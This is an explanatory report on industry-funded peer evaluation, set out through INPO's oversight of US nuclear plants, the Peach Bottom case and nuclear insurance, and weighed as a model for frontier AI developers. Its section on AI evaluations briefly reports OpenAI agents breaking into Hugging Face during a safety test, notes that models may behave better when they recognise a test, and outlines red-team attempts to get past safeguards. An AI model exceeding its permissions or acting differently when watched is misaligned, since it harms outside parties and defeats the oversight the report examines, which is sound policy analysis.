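# Industry-funded peer evaluation of AI developers and its relation to government testing

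## What a peer evaluation body is and who tests frontier AI now

A peer evaluation body is an organisation, funded by the companies in an industry, that sends experts to assess each of those companies. Many of the experts come from other member companies. The best-known example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the US nuclear power industry founded in December 1979, about nine months after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. INPO works alongside a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which alone can license a plant or fine its owner. In 2026, several academics and AI executives suggested that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) should also set up some system for scrutinising each other.

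### Four ways to check a company

A company that runs a dangerous technology can check itself, let its peers check it, hire an outside auditor or be inspected by the government. Hazardous industries often combine these. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though real cases differ in some respects.

| | Who pays | Who inspects | Who sees the report | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
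| Self-assessment | The company | Its own staff | Whoever the company chooses | Its own managers |
| Peer evaluation | All the members, through dues | The body's staff and experts from other members | The inspected company and the body, seldom the public | Nobody by law; members put pressure on one another |
| Third-party audit | Usually the audited company | An outside firm or non-profit | The company's board in full, the public perhaps in summary | Nobody directly; customers, insurers or regulators may act on a bad report |
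| Government inspection | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | Public officials | The regulator, and often the public | The regulator, with fines, orders or the loss of a licence |

The people who run a reactor or an AI model understand it better than anyone else, which gives self-assessment an advantage. But when they report no problems, an outsider cannot tell whether the report is honest or self-serving. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical of AI companies "checking their own homework", because that approach has a poor record in other industries.

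Brundage and colleagues instead propose third-party audits. An organisation that is neither the developer, a rival developer nor the government gets deep access to confidential material, checks whether the company's safety claims are true, and compares its practices with outside standards. The weak point is that an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditing and industry. They also call for an urgent search for other ways to fund audits.

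Government inspection is backed by law. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by the US Congress's auditors, the NRC writes standards, inspects plants, issues notices of violation and levies civil penalties. INPO has no such powers. It sets its members objectives that go beyond the legal minimum, lets them choose how to meet them, and relies on peer pressure and shared experience to move them toward those objectives. It also keeps its reports from the public. The NRC's resident inspectors had to read the reports, but under the procedures GAO reviewed, they could not take them away or use them as a basis for regulatory action.

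Self-regulatory organisations are easy to confuse with peer evaluation bodies because industry funds both. But a self-regulatory organisation writes rules for its members and punishes those who break them, usually under a government agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for US brokers, under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Unlike INPO, which cannot fine power companies, FINRA can fine brokers. People invoke both models for AI, sometimes in the same article, but companies that join have quite different obligations under each.

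### Why companies pay for their own inspectors

On 28 March 1979, a fairly minor cooling fault at Three Mile Island led to a partial meltdown of the reactor. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, describes the accident in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Investigators traced it to design flaws in instruments and alarms and to inadequate emergency training. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. The accident may not account for the whole fall, because the figures are two years apart and *The China Syndrome*, a Hollywood film about a nuclear meltdown, had opened 12 days before it. Still, the loss of support affected every company that owned a reactor, including those that had done nothing wrong.

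This is the shared-reputation motive. The public cannot judge how well a particular company runs its reactor, so it judges all reactors by the worst news about any of them. A careful operator then carries a risk that it cannot remove by being more careful at its own plants. Bhardwaj calls companies in this position "hostages of one another". The careful operator has to find out which other operators are careless and get them to change. Those operators are unlikely to let in a company that refuses inspection itself, so everyone has to submit to inspection. Dues and some awkward weeks with visiting engineers are a small burden compared with having a plant closed because of another company's mistake.

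David Victor, a professor at the University of California San Diego, argues in the L.A. Times that industries regulate themselves less from altruism than from fear of a disaster and of the heavier regulation that government might impose if they did nothing. He says the inspectors should be peers because the nuclear industry itself had the best experts, and a review by people who do not know what to look for can be worse than none. Victor sits on INPO's advisory board, so his praise for its record may be biased, but his point about expertise does not depend on that record.

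The industry also faced pressure from outside. President Carter had appointed a 12-person commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident, and it reported on 30 October 1979. AIP's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* reports that the commission found the main cause to be "people-related problems and not equipment problems". That diagnosis largely explains the remedy, because it is much harder for a regulator to write a rule that makes managers curious about small faults, or operators good at handling situations nobody has rehearsed, than to write a rule about a valve and check the valve.

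In its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the Kemeny Commission held that the volume of Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulations tended to make companies focus on meeting the rules and lose sight of safety as a whole. Its main recommendation to the industry was that companies must "set and police" their own "standards of excellence", because meeting government requirements does not guarantee safety. In the same paragraph, the commission said that the government agency should prescribe strict standards, so it was not recommending industry policing alone.

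Bhardwaj thinks the core problem is similar in AI. If one developer pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel that they have to follow, and a serious incident at one could discredit them all. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, raises the related worry that the company makes its safety decisions without knowing whether other developers hold to comparable standards. This worry is more about being undercut by competitors than about being discredited by their failures, but mutual inspection would help with both.

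Peer evaluation faces more obstacles in AI, though, than it did in nuclear power in 1979. American power companies then mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they risked little by showing another utility's engineer around a plant, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Victor doubts that any AI incident so far has been bad enough to prompt serious self-regulation, and he suspects that the US government can no longer credibly threaten to step in. Without that threat, one of the two motives he identifies for self-regulation mostly disappears. Bhardwaj concedes that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms and that a nuclear plant is harder to hide than a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

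### What a frontier AI evaluation measures

AI evaluators spend much of their time running tests on a model, whereas nuclear inspectors walk around a plant, watch people work and read maintenance records. The AI tests fall into three groups.

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do if someone used it to cause harm. The evaluator gives the model a task that would matter to a criminal or a hostile state, such as finding a software flaw and writing an attack that exploits it. The evaluator also provides the necessary tools and counts how often the model succeeds. Because these tests aim to find the upper limit of the model's abilities, evaluators prefer a version that does not refuse, and they allow it several attempts.

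Tests of safeguards instead leave the refusals and filters on, and evaluators try to get past them with disguised requests, invented pretexts and any other method they can think of. This shows how much skill and effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Neither capability results nor safeguard results mean much alone. A highly capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker one whose safeguards anybody can get past, and safeguards hardly matter on a model that could not do the harm anyway.

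The remaining group of tests looks for unwanted behaviour when nobody has asked the model to do harm. The evaluator gives the model an ordinary job in a setting that offers a chance to cheat, deceive or exceed its permissions, and watches what it does. Such tests can go wrong. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that during one safety test, a group of OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a real site that hosts open-source code. A model may also recognise a test and behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

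Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, not just its models, because a model can cause harm even if the developer only uses it internally. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The evidence would include interviews with staff, records of how the company made its safety decisions, and figures on how it allocates its computing power. The review of the company is the part of an AI evaluation most like a nuclear one, because it examines people and management, where the Kemeny Commission found the problems.

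Audit conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They propose periodic deep reviews for slow-changing matters such as safety culture, a fresh review after every major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring for the rest. When GAO examined INPO, it found that each plant was evaluated about once every 17 months, an interval at which a frontier model might well be obsolete by the second visit.

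They grade the confidence an audit can give on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the highest, the auditor can rule out that the company is deceiving it about anything that matters. In January 2026, they judged that the best practice at the time reached level one and that the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. That estimate may be out of date, but it suggests that no evaluator, including a peer, could yet rule out such deception.

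### Who does the testing in December 2026

Developers test their own models. Third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test some of them, typically under individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of this work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, and the UK AI Security Institute tests them for the British government. In September, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December, the six companies agreed to form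 an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

All of this is self-assessment, third-party audit or government testing. An industry body would be new, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they meant to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had announced no launch by early December. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that they had wanted federal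 oversight at first. The idea goes back to a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who modelled the body on FINRA. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as expecting the money to "mostly come from industry". According to 李, whether the body would test models itself was still under discussion in September.

### Three open questions

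Peer evaluation may not work for AI. The nuclear arrangement depends on borrowing good engineers from other members, and Victor expects few AI companies to lend out key staff or let trade secrets leave with them. He would instead hire engineers who care about the problem and pay them well. That might work, but a body with its own permanent staff starts to look like an industry-funded third-party auditor, and its staff would have to keep up with a technology they no longer build.

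In some industries, a regulator treats a pass from a private body as proof that a company meets the government's own requirements, an arrangement called deemed status. This saves public money and gives the private inspection real weight, but the government may miss whatever the private inspectors miss. Two members of Congress raised a similar concern in 1990, when they asked GAO to find out whether the NRC was substituting INPO's work for its own. Congress now faces a similar choice for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations.

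Peer evaluation depends on candour, meaning a member's willingness to tell the evaluators about faults they would not otherwise find, because a visiting team sees only a small part of any plant or company. A power company that admitted a weakness to INPO in 1990 was telling other power companies, in confidence, about a problem they might well have too. Candour could fail among AI developers because they would be making such disclosures to competitors, perhaps about a flaw in a product they are selling or a capability they have not yet announced.

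## How nuclear operators evaluate one another's plants

INPO evaluates each plant in a repeating cycle. It sets standards, follows the plant's operating data, sends a team to the site, rates what the team saw and reports to the utility's chief executive. The utility replies in writing, and the next team checks whether the utility did what it promised. INPO describes the current version of this cycle in a chapter it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Because INPO is describing itself, the chapter is a better source on the procedure than on how well it works.

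### Who pays and who inspects

Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, which has 22 members. Its operating budget is about $110 million a year, or about $5 million per member, and comes mostly from dues based on how many sites and reactors a member has. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), INPO executive vice president Jeff Place estimates that recovering from even a very simple scram (an emergency shutdown of a reactor) costs roughly $10 million. On his figure, preventing 11 simple scrams a year across more than 90 reactors would save about as much as INPO's annual budget.

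INPO has a staff of about 375. About 305 are permanent, and utilities lend it the rest for 18 to 24 months at a time. These borrowed employees make up about a third of the technical staff. INPO also expected to borrow about 650 people in 2025 for single visits and other short jobs. They know how their own plants currently do the same work, and they take home what they see. David Victor doubts that AI companies would copy this part of the arrangement.

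INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and chief executives of member companies, so the people whose plants it inspects also choose who runs it. An advisory council of 10 to 15 outsiders, including scientists, educators and business executives, reviews its work but can only advise. INPO considers independence one of the reasons it is effective. The board's structure does not guarantee that independence, which seems to depend on the chief executives fearing carelessness at other companies' plants more than harsh evaluations of their own.

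### Standards above the legal minimum

The evaluators compare each plant with the performance objectives and criteria, a document INPO publishes for its members. Each objective describes a result that a well-run plant achieves, and the criteria under it describe what an evaluator should find there. The document covers 15 areas, including departments such as operations, maintenance, chemistry and fire protection, and matters that involve several departments, such as how the plant schedules its work, how it learns from events and whether its equipment still matches the approved design. INPO fills gaps with separate principles documents. It issued one on leadership and teamwork in 2015 and two more in 2024, on staff proficiency and on resilience to outside threats such as extreme weather.

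An NRC inspector checks whether a plant complies with federal rules in specific areas, for example whether workers followed the written procedure for testing a valve. An INPO evaluator can also ask whether the workers understood why the steps come in that order, and whether their supervisor noticed when they hurried.

INPO's standards also change more easily than legal ones. Its teams judge a plant partly by the best practice they have seen elsewhere, so expectations rise whenever the good plants improve. INPO writes the standards with its members' help but makes no allowance for an individual utility's circumstances. If a labour agreement prevents a utility from meeting a standard, the utility has to resolve the conflict.

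Evaluating how well a plant is managed gives less certain results than checking whether it follows rules. Two inspectors will usually agree on whether a valve test is overdue, but they may well disagree about whether a management team has become complacent. INPO's standards were also developed around large conventional reactors, as Place acknowledges, and companies with other designs are not sure that they fit. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join as early as that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors.

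### Following a plant between visits

In 2014, INPO began monitoring plants continuously in addition to visiting them. Plants send operating data to a central database every month, and INPO's specialists look for small signs of decline. Each monitoring leader follows about six stations and reviews them with the other leaders twice a quarter. Station managers also receive a written summary of their plant's condition twice a quarter. INPO has used neural networks in one of its performance indicators for about a decade and is now trying more powerful AI methods on the data.

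INPO also plots each station's performance against what it calls sustainability, meaning how likely good results are to last. A plant with excellent output whose managers have stopped looking for faults would do well on performance and badly on sustainability. Since 2021, INPO has used both measures to decide how closely to work with each station. The strongest get routine contact. Stations with gaps have to produce a detailed improvement plan, and INPO gives targeted help if they make too little progress. The weakest generally cannot recover alone, so INPO and other companies help them carry out a recovery plan.

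The plants supply all of these data themselves, though. Under the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO, each plant is ultimately responsible for the accuracy of the performance figures it submits, and the NRC agreed to check those figures with the plant before using them in a decision about it. A utility that misjudges its own plant's condition may submit figures that look good, which is a good reason to inspect the plant directly.

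### The visit and what follows it

Visits have become less frequent. An April 1983 agreement set an average of about 15 months between evaluations of an operating plant. The NRC keeps the agreement on file with *Meeting with INPO* (1982), a memo by Denton, its head of reactor regulation. GAO found that the interval was about 17 months by 1991. It is now about two years, and only every other visit is a full review.

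| Kind of visit | How often | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Full peer review | About every four years | The whole plant |
| Continuum site visit | Midway between full reviews | Performance and sustainability, in more depth at weaker plants |
| Corporate review | Every six years, with a follow-up after two and a half to three years | How head office supports and oversees its plants |
| Training accreditation | Every six years | The programmes that train plant staff |

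A full peer review has historically needed 18 to 25 people, usually for about two weeks on site. The continuum site visit, which INPO introduced in 2021, starts with a core team of four: the monitoring leader who has been following the plant, a specialist in how organisations work, an INPO representative for the closing meeting and one person from the industry. INPO adds people if the plant's record warrants it, and can change the size of the team during the evaluation. It designed the new system partly to reduce the burden on plants that consistently do well. This is a sensible use of limited staff, as long as the monitoring correctly identifies those plants.

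Before the main visit, evaluators analyse the plant's data and watch the staff during a refuelling outage or another busy period, when bad habits are more likely to show. During the visit, they put control-room crews through simulated emergencies. Where the timing allows, they also watch real start-ups and shutdowns, fire drills and emergency exercises. They look at the plant's own quality checks too, because those have to catch problems in the two years between evaluations.

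The evaluators then turn many small observations into a few findings. Suppose one sees a technician skip a step in a test, another hears a crew in the simulator fail to repeat back an instruction, and a third learns that managers closed several old fault reports without visiting the equipment. Each lapse is minor, but together they may mean that supervisors have stopped correcting small errors. The team compares that pattern with the objectives and criteria, and with what its members have seen at better plants, before it records an area for improvement. Reporting the problem with supervision, rather than just listing the three lapses, gives the utility a chance to prevent similar lapses instead of only correcting those three.

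The plant receives an overall score from 1 (the best) to 5. The team also summarises the values that INPO thinks keep performance high, such as willingness to find and correct one's own faults. INPO's department managers then assess 13 areas and give a six-month forecast for each.

INPO presents the results to the utility's chief executive at a closing meeting. The discussion always includes safety culture, which the industry defines as the values and behaviours that make nuclear safety "the overriding priority". INPO often also shares the team's subjective impressions, so that the utility can deal with a possible problem before it affects the plant. A regulator would find this difficult, because a company that is willing to consider such impressions in private has every reason to contest them when they might lead to a penalty.

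The utility then replies in writing on each area that needs improvement, and the next evaluation follows up on those replies. These steps appear in the 2007 NRC memorandum and, in almost the same form, in the 1983 agreement. INPO expects members to deal with every weakness, and the pressure to do so comes mainly from other chief executives and from the effect of the results on insurance rates. Two years is a long time for a serious weakness to go unchecked, so a good deal now depends on what the monitoring leader notices between evaluations.

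### Turning one plant's incident into a lesson for the others

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required each utility to review events at other companies' plants as well as its own. American plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year, and a utility would have needed a large staff to read them all. INPO therefore set up a central service, the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network. Its engineers screened the reports, picked out the events that could happen elsewhere, analysed them and circulated the lessons. The NRC endorsed the service in a 1982 letter. Utilities could leave the first screening to INPO, but each still had to get the lessons to the right people and act on the recommendations.

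GAO describes one such event. In June 1989, poor drainage at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina led to an electrical fault. While trying to clear it, the maintenance crew put a jumper cable in the wrong place across a transformer. Two pumps that circulate water through the reactor lost power, and the operator had to shut the reactor down. In late September, INPO sent its members a report that attributed the event to a lack of preventive maintenance, and it began planning a wider report on similar power losses at three plants. The original mistakes were ordinary, and any other plant could check its own drainage.

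Under the current programme, members must report the most urgent events within six working days of discovering them, and the rest within about 30 or 90 days. INPO then issues event reports at four levels. Reports at levels 1 and 2 contain recommendations that every member must evaluate and act on, and evaluation teams check at their next visit whether the station's response worked. Level 3 reports on important events and level 4 reports on trends contain no recommendations.

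In about two years, INPO turned a problem with fuel rods at some plants into a binding expectation for all plants, without the government having to write a rule. In 2017 and 2018, teams of one INPO fuel specialist and two engineers from other companies visited plants where fuel rods had recently failed. They collected information on the causes and on the remedies each plant was trying. INPO circulated a report on the trend in mid-2018, and in 2019 it issued a level 2 report with a new standard for preventing failures caused by debris.

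The arrangement has also continued even though American utilities now compete with one another in some places. To address this, INPO keeps the details of each plant's evaluation, the performance of individual employees and data about power markets out of general circulation. It also expects members not to use what they learn for competitive advantage. INPO says operators still value the exchange. This is only mildly encouraging for AI, because a nuclear safety warning, such as one about a leaking valve, seldom helps one utility take another's customers.

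### Taking the method abroad

Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident damaged public trust in reactors far beyond the Soviet Union. WANO applied INPO's approach internationally, with teams of operators from different countries reviewing one another's plants. INPO runs the Atlanta centre, one of WANO's four regional centres. Its members are the American utilities and operators in Canada, China, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

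The American and international systems have since largely merged. The full review of a US plant is formally a WANO peer review, and INPO and WANO have jointly published objectives and criteria for reviewers everywhere to use. INPO invites foreign engineers onto its teams, and American plants learn from events at several hundred reactors abroad. Since 2019, the Atlanta centre has also helped reactors at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates and at Haiyang and Shidao Bay in China move from construction to operation.

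INPO's authority is weaker outside the United States, where stations voluntarily follow its policy on how closely it deals with each plant. INPO's policy is to give WANO all its principles documents, guidelines and event reports, but in recent years increasingly complex American export controls have reduced what it can share. An international body for AI would probably face the same problem earlier, because many governments already treat the technology as a strategic asset.

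### What the performance record can prove

American reactors run far better than they used to. The usual measure is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant generates as a share of what it would generate running constantly at full power. The average was 71% in 1992. At the end of 2024, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC report, the median plant had a capability factor above 93%. Capability factor leaves out losses beyond the managers' control, so the comparison slightly overstates the improvement, but the difference in definitions is too small to explain it. Power Magazine credits the turnaround since the 1980s to a long effort to improve plant practices and personnel, which is close to what INPO does.

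Unplanned shutdowns, or scrams, have also become much less frequent, and INPO reports that workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates are near record lows. But after two years of record-low scram rates, scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO traced the rise to equipment such as feedwater systems, turbine generators and main transformers. The industry's current strategy aims to halve consequential events from the 2021 level, which INPO concedes "is proving to be challenging".

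These figures measure reliability more directly than safety. Reliable plants are often safer, because frequent breakdowns give operators more chances to make a dangerous mistake. But a reactor can produce power steadily while a serious hazard grows unnoticed, as the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did before 2002. INPO also reports that far fewer stations now receive low ratings, but this is even weaker evidence because INPO awards the ratings.

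In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, Khan (1998) studied INPO's contribution through a computer simulation. She used system dynamics, a method for modelling quantities that build up or run down over time and affect one another. For example, a backlog of repairs causes breakdowns, which take up the time that staff need to clear the backlog. Khan first modelled how information flows through the nuclear industry and how INPO runs itself, then connected this to an existing model of a nuclear utility to see how learning from INPO would change the utility's performance.

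Camacho reports results from MIT modelling done the same year, almost certainly this work. In the model, INPO's activities led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output, even when their purpose was safety. This makes sense if a utility that learns from other plants' failures spends less time on emergency repairs and more on prevention. The simulation shows that this mechanism could work, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the effect was, because the result depends heavily on how much the modeller assumes a utility learns from INPO.

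The question is hard to settle from the real record because every American operator joined INPO, leaving no similar American plants outside it for comparison. Foreign plants are little help either, since WANO was spreading similar methods among them from 1989. Three Mile Island also brought a sudden and lasting increase in NRC safety regulation, and state commissions became more willing to stop utilities from passing operating costs on to customers. Either change could have made managers more careful.

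After the accident, operators also lengthened the planned time between refuellings from 12 months to 18. If refuelling takes two months, a plant that runs for 12 months between refuellings is available 86% of the time, while one that runs for 18 months is available 90% of the time. The capacity factor would therefore rise by about four points even if operators had not become any better at running reactors.

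Ownership and incentives changed too. From the 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies with many reactors bought plants from smaller utilities. A regulated utility could often recover its costs from customers even when a plant stood idle, but an owner that sells at the market price loses revenue for every idle hour. Some poorly performing plants also closed, which raised the average. In 1992, 13 years after INPO was founded, the average capacity factor was still only 71%, so much of the improvement came while markets were opening. Financial incentives may therefore have done more than peer pressure, or plants may have taken a long time to apply INPO's lessons. Industry-wide figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

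INPO's campaigns on particular problems are more informative because they have a starting date. Main generator failures that cut production or lengthened an outage doubled between 1999 and 2003. INPO began special visits in 2004, suspended them once performance improved, and resumed monitoring in 2016 when reliability problems increased again. In 2016, it also noticed more events caused by weaknesses in operators' basic skills. It made more than 20 visits over the next two years and reports a lasting improvement.

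The timing fits, but INPO steps in when the figures are unusually bad, and such figures tend to improve anyway. The numbers are also small. Scrams caused by generator problems had risen from about two a year to about five. A better test would send visitors to some of the affected plants at once and to the others a year later, but a safety body seems very unlikely to agree to that.

The remaining evidence is the opinions of people who have seen INPO's work up close, which are mostly favourable. NRC inspectors accompanied some INPO teams in the early 1980s. The NRC staff who then ran the agency's own inspections of plant management, using teams of 6 to 10, later told GAO that INPO's evaluations were effective and more comprehensive than theirs. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", though he has also cited the industry's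 strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections. But NRC staff told GAO in 1991 that INPO's findings were very general and that resident inspectors already knew about any significant safety problems in them. Both views could be right, because a team can examine far more than a regulator does and still report mainly broad weaknesses in management.

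## What makes members act on the findings

INPO cannot fine a utility or close its plant, so a chief executive who dislikes an evaluation could ignore it. The main deterrent is pressure from fellow chief executives, insurers and the NRC. FINRA relies less on outside pressure because it can punish brokers itself.

### Peer pressure at Peach Bottom

INPO relies heavily on embarrassment. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives every plant's score. A chief executive whose plant had a 5, the worst score, had to sit among the people who would share the blame if the plant had an accident.

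This pressure failed for years at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor station in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, set out the history in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. The letter is public because Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC. It is INPO's account of its own warnings, so it probably favors INPO, but Austin conceded that the company had responded inadequately to those warnings.

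The warnings began in December 1984, when INPO's evaluators found clear signs of decline. They told the chief executive and the chief operating officer that supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and that plant managers feared head office would overrule them if they did. INPO returned earlier than usual, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and wrote again when the company's managers reacted defensively at the closing meeting. In April 1986, a small team checked on progress, and Pate met the two top executives privately about an error with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. That autumn the score improved slightly, to 4.

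The NRC had little more success. One of its inspectors had seen an operator apparently asleep in June 1985. A year later, the NRC criticised the plant's management and proposed a fine for operators' errors (it had already imposed three), and its most senior staff official wrote to the company's chief executive. The NRC's chairman met the chief executive in November 1986. The company had now heard much the same criticism from the NRC, which could punish it, as from a body without that power. It responded with two improvement programmes and some new managers, but the operators' behaviour did not change.

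People working inside the plant exposed the problem. In late 1986, the company hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the control-room crews and make them more professional. The operators resented the engineers, who told managers what they were seeing and, when that achieved nothing, told the NRC. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, many of the problems occurred on the overnight shift. An evaluation team visiting for a couple of weeks is unlikely to catch people sleeping at night, since they will presumably stay awake during the visit.

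On 31 March 1987, a week after it received the reports, the NRC ordered the company to shut down the reactor that was running and keep both reactors shut until the NRC approved a plan for operating them safely. INPO could not do this. The shutdown eventually cost the company about $250 million for plant modifications, replacement electricity and its share of a $1.25 million fine. The fine was the largest in the NRC's history but tiny compared with the cost of an idle plant.

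After the shutdown, INPO insisted that head office was to blame. In April 1987, at the chief executive's request, it set up a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The company sent the NRC a recovery plan in August without properly consulting the panel. In the plan, the company gave poor leadership by plant managers as one root cause and admitted only that head office had been slow to notice how bad things were.

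Pate briefed the board's nuclear committee on 28 August. He told the directors that the plan might well persuade the NRC to allow a restart, but the improvements were unlikely to last because the company's basic approach to running reactors had not changed. Few regulators would warn a company that it might satisfy the government and still fail.

The chief operating officer travelled to Atlanta in September to dispute this. He told Pate that an outside consultancy had examined the company and found the trouble confined to the plant. The next day, the consultancy's president told Pate that the trouble came from head office and that he had made this clear to the executives some weeks earlier. On 14 September, the executives also told the NRC's commissioners that the trouble was confined to the plant, but the commissioners did not accept this explanation. A spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles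 Times' *The Nation* (1987) called chairman Lando Zech's response the "strongest tongue-lashing" he had ever heard Zech give. In October, the NRC put off any further review until the company revised its plan.

INPO evaluated the plant again that September and gave it another 5. When a team reported on a visit to head office the following month, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised. In December, the company refused to show INPO its interviews about the sleeping operators until Pate insisted. The file was about seven inches thick and included an allegation that everybody in the control room had once been asleep at the same time.

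In January 1988 Pate bypassed the company's executives and wrote to the board committee. He said that the company had removed shift supervisors and the plant manager but had apparently held nobody at head office accountable, and that operators would conclude they were scapegoats. He also asked the company to show the letter to every director, the plant's co-owners, its insurer and senior NRC officials. INPO cannot impose penalties itself, so informing those who can seems to be about the strongest step it can take.

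Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January, commenting that it raised no new substantive issues. He and the chief executive retired in March, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). The company appointed a new chief executive and head of nuclear operations, and in April it submitted a revised plan that responded to these changes and to some of INPO's recommendations. The NRC accepted the plan in October 1988 and voted for a restart in April 1989.

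The letter was not the only pressure on the company before the departures. By then the reactors had been idle for ten months and the NRC had shelved the company's first plan. TMIA (2019), an activist group, more or less credits the letter with the departures, although it dates Austin's resignation to early February. The NRC later attributed the company's eventual full response to prodding by the NRC and other outside organisations.

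INPO diagnosed the management problem more than two years before the shutdown but could not get the company to fix it. When INPO appealed to the board, the company was already losing money every day, which gave the directors a strong reason to listen. INPO may still have made a real difference then, because the NRC's order required an acceptable plan, not new executives. On this evidence, though, peer pressure achieved much more after the regulator ordered a shutdown than it had alone.

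### Insurance and the shared bill for an accident

The insurer on Pate's list was Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a group that utilities sponsor. It covers damage to a plant and part of the cost of replacement electricity during an outage. NEIL had required Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of cover, to let INPO send NEIL every evaluation of the company's reactors, and the company had agreed in November 1984. GAO found in 1991 that NEIL received INPO's reports but the companies insuring utilities against claims from the public did not.

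An insurer that has read a bad evaluation can charge more or refuse to renew. This gives a chief executive a financial reason to care about the score, even if they don't care what other chief executives think. The insurer's decision also reaches people who would never read an INPO report, such as the company's finance staff. Camacho reports that insurers still use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

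Peach Bottom is a reason for caution here too. NEIL gained the right to see the evaluations a month before INPO's first warning, yet Pate's long chronology mentions no action by NEIL before the shutdown. NEIL may have quietly raised the premium, but if so, the increase was not enough to change how the company ran the plant.

Liability for harm to the public works differently. A serious reactor accident could cost far more than its owner is worth, and a company that would go bankrupt either way saves nothing by preventing the worst part of the damage. The Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, deals with this in layers. Each operator must buy as much private insurance as it can get. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country must pay a share, called a retrospective premium. The government backs the pool if that money runs out too.

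Suppose an accident does $2 billion more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, and the owners of 100 reactors split the excess equally per reactor. Each owner then pays $20 million per reactor, however well it runs them, so a company with ten reactors pays $200 million for another company's accident.

This gives every operator a good reason to worry about the others. In an essay on insurance for AI, aashishreddy argues that INPO emerged partly because operators recognised this. The dates suggest that the effect was modest. Congress introduced retrospective premiums in 1975, but the industry did not found INPO until 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The shared bill encourages operators to put pressure on less safe companies, but because it does not depend on a company's INPO score, it gives those companies little incentive of their own to improve.

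The private insurers also add some pressure. They have sent engineers to inspect the plants, built their own risk models and made recommendations to operators. aashishreddy doubts that AI insurers could do this yet. Reactor designs changed slowly and tended to fail in ways engineers understood, whereas AI models change quickly and have no record of catastrophes from which to estimate a base rate. It is also harder to prove that a model caused a particular harm when several people acted between its output and the damage.

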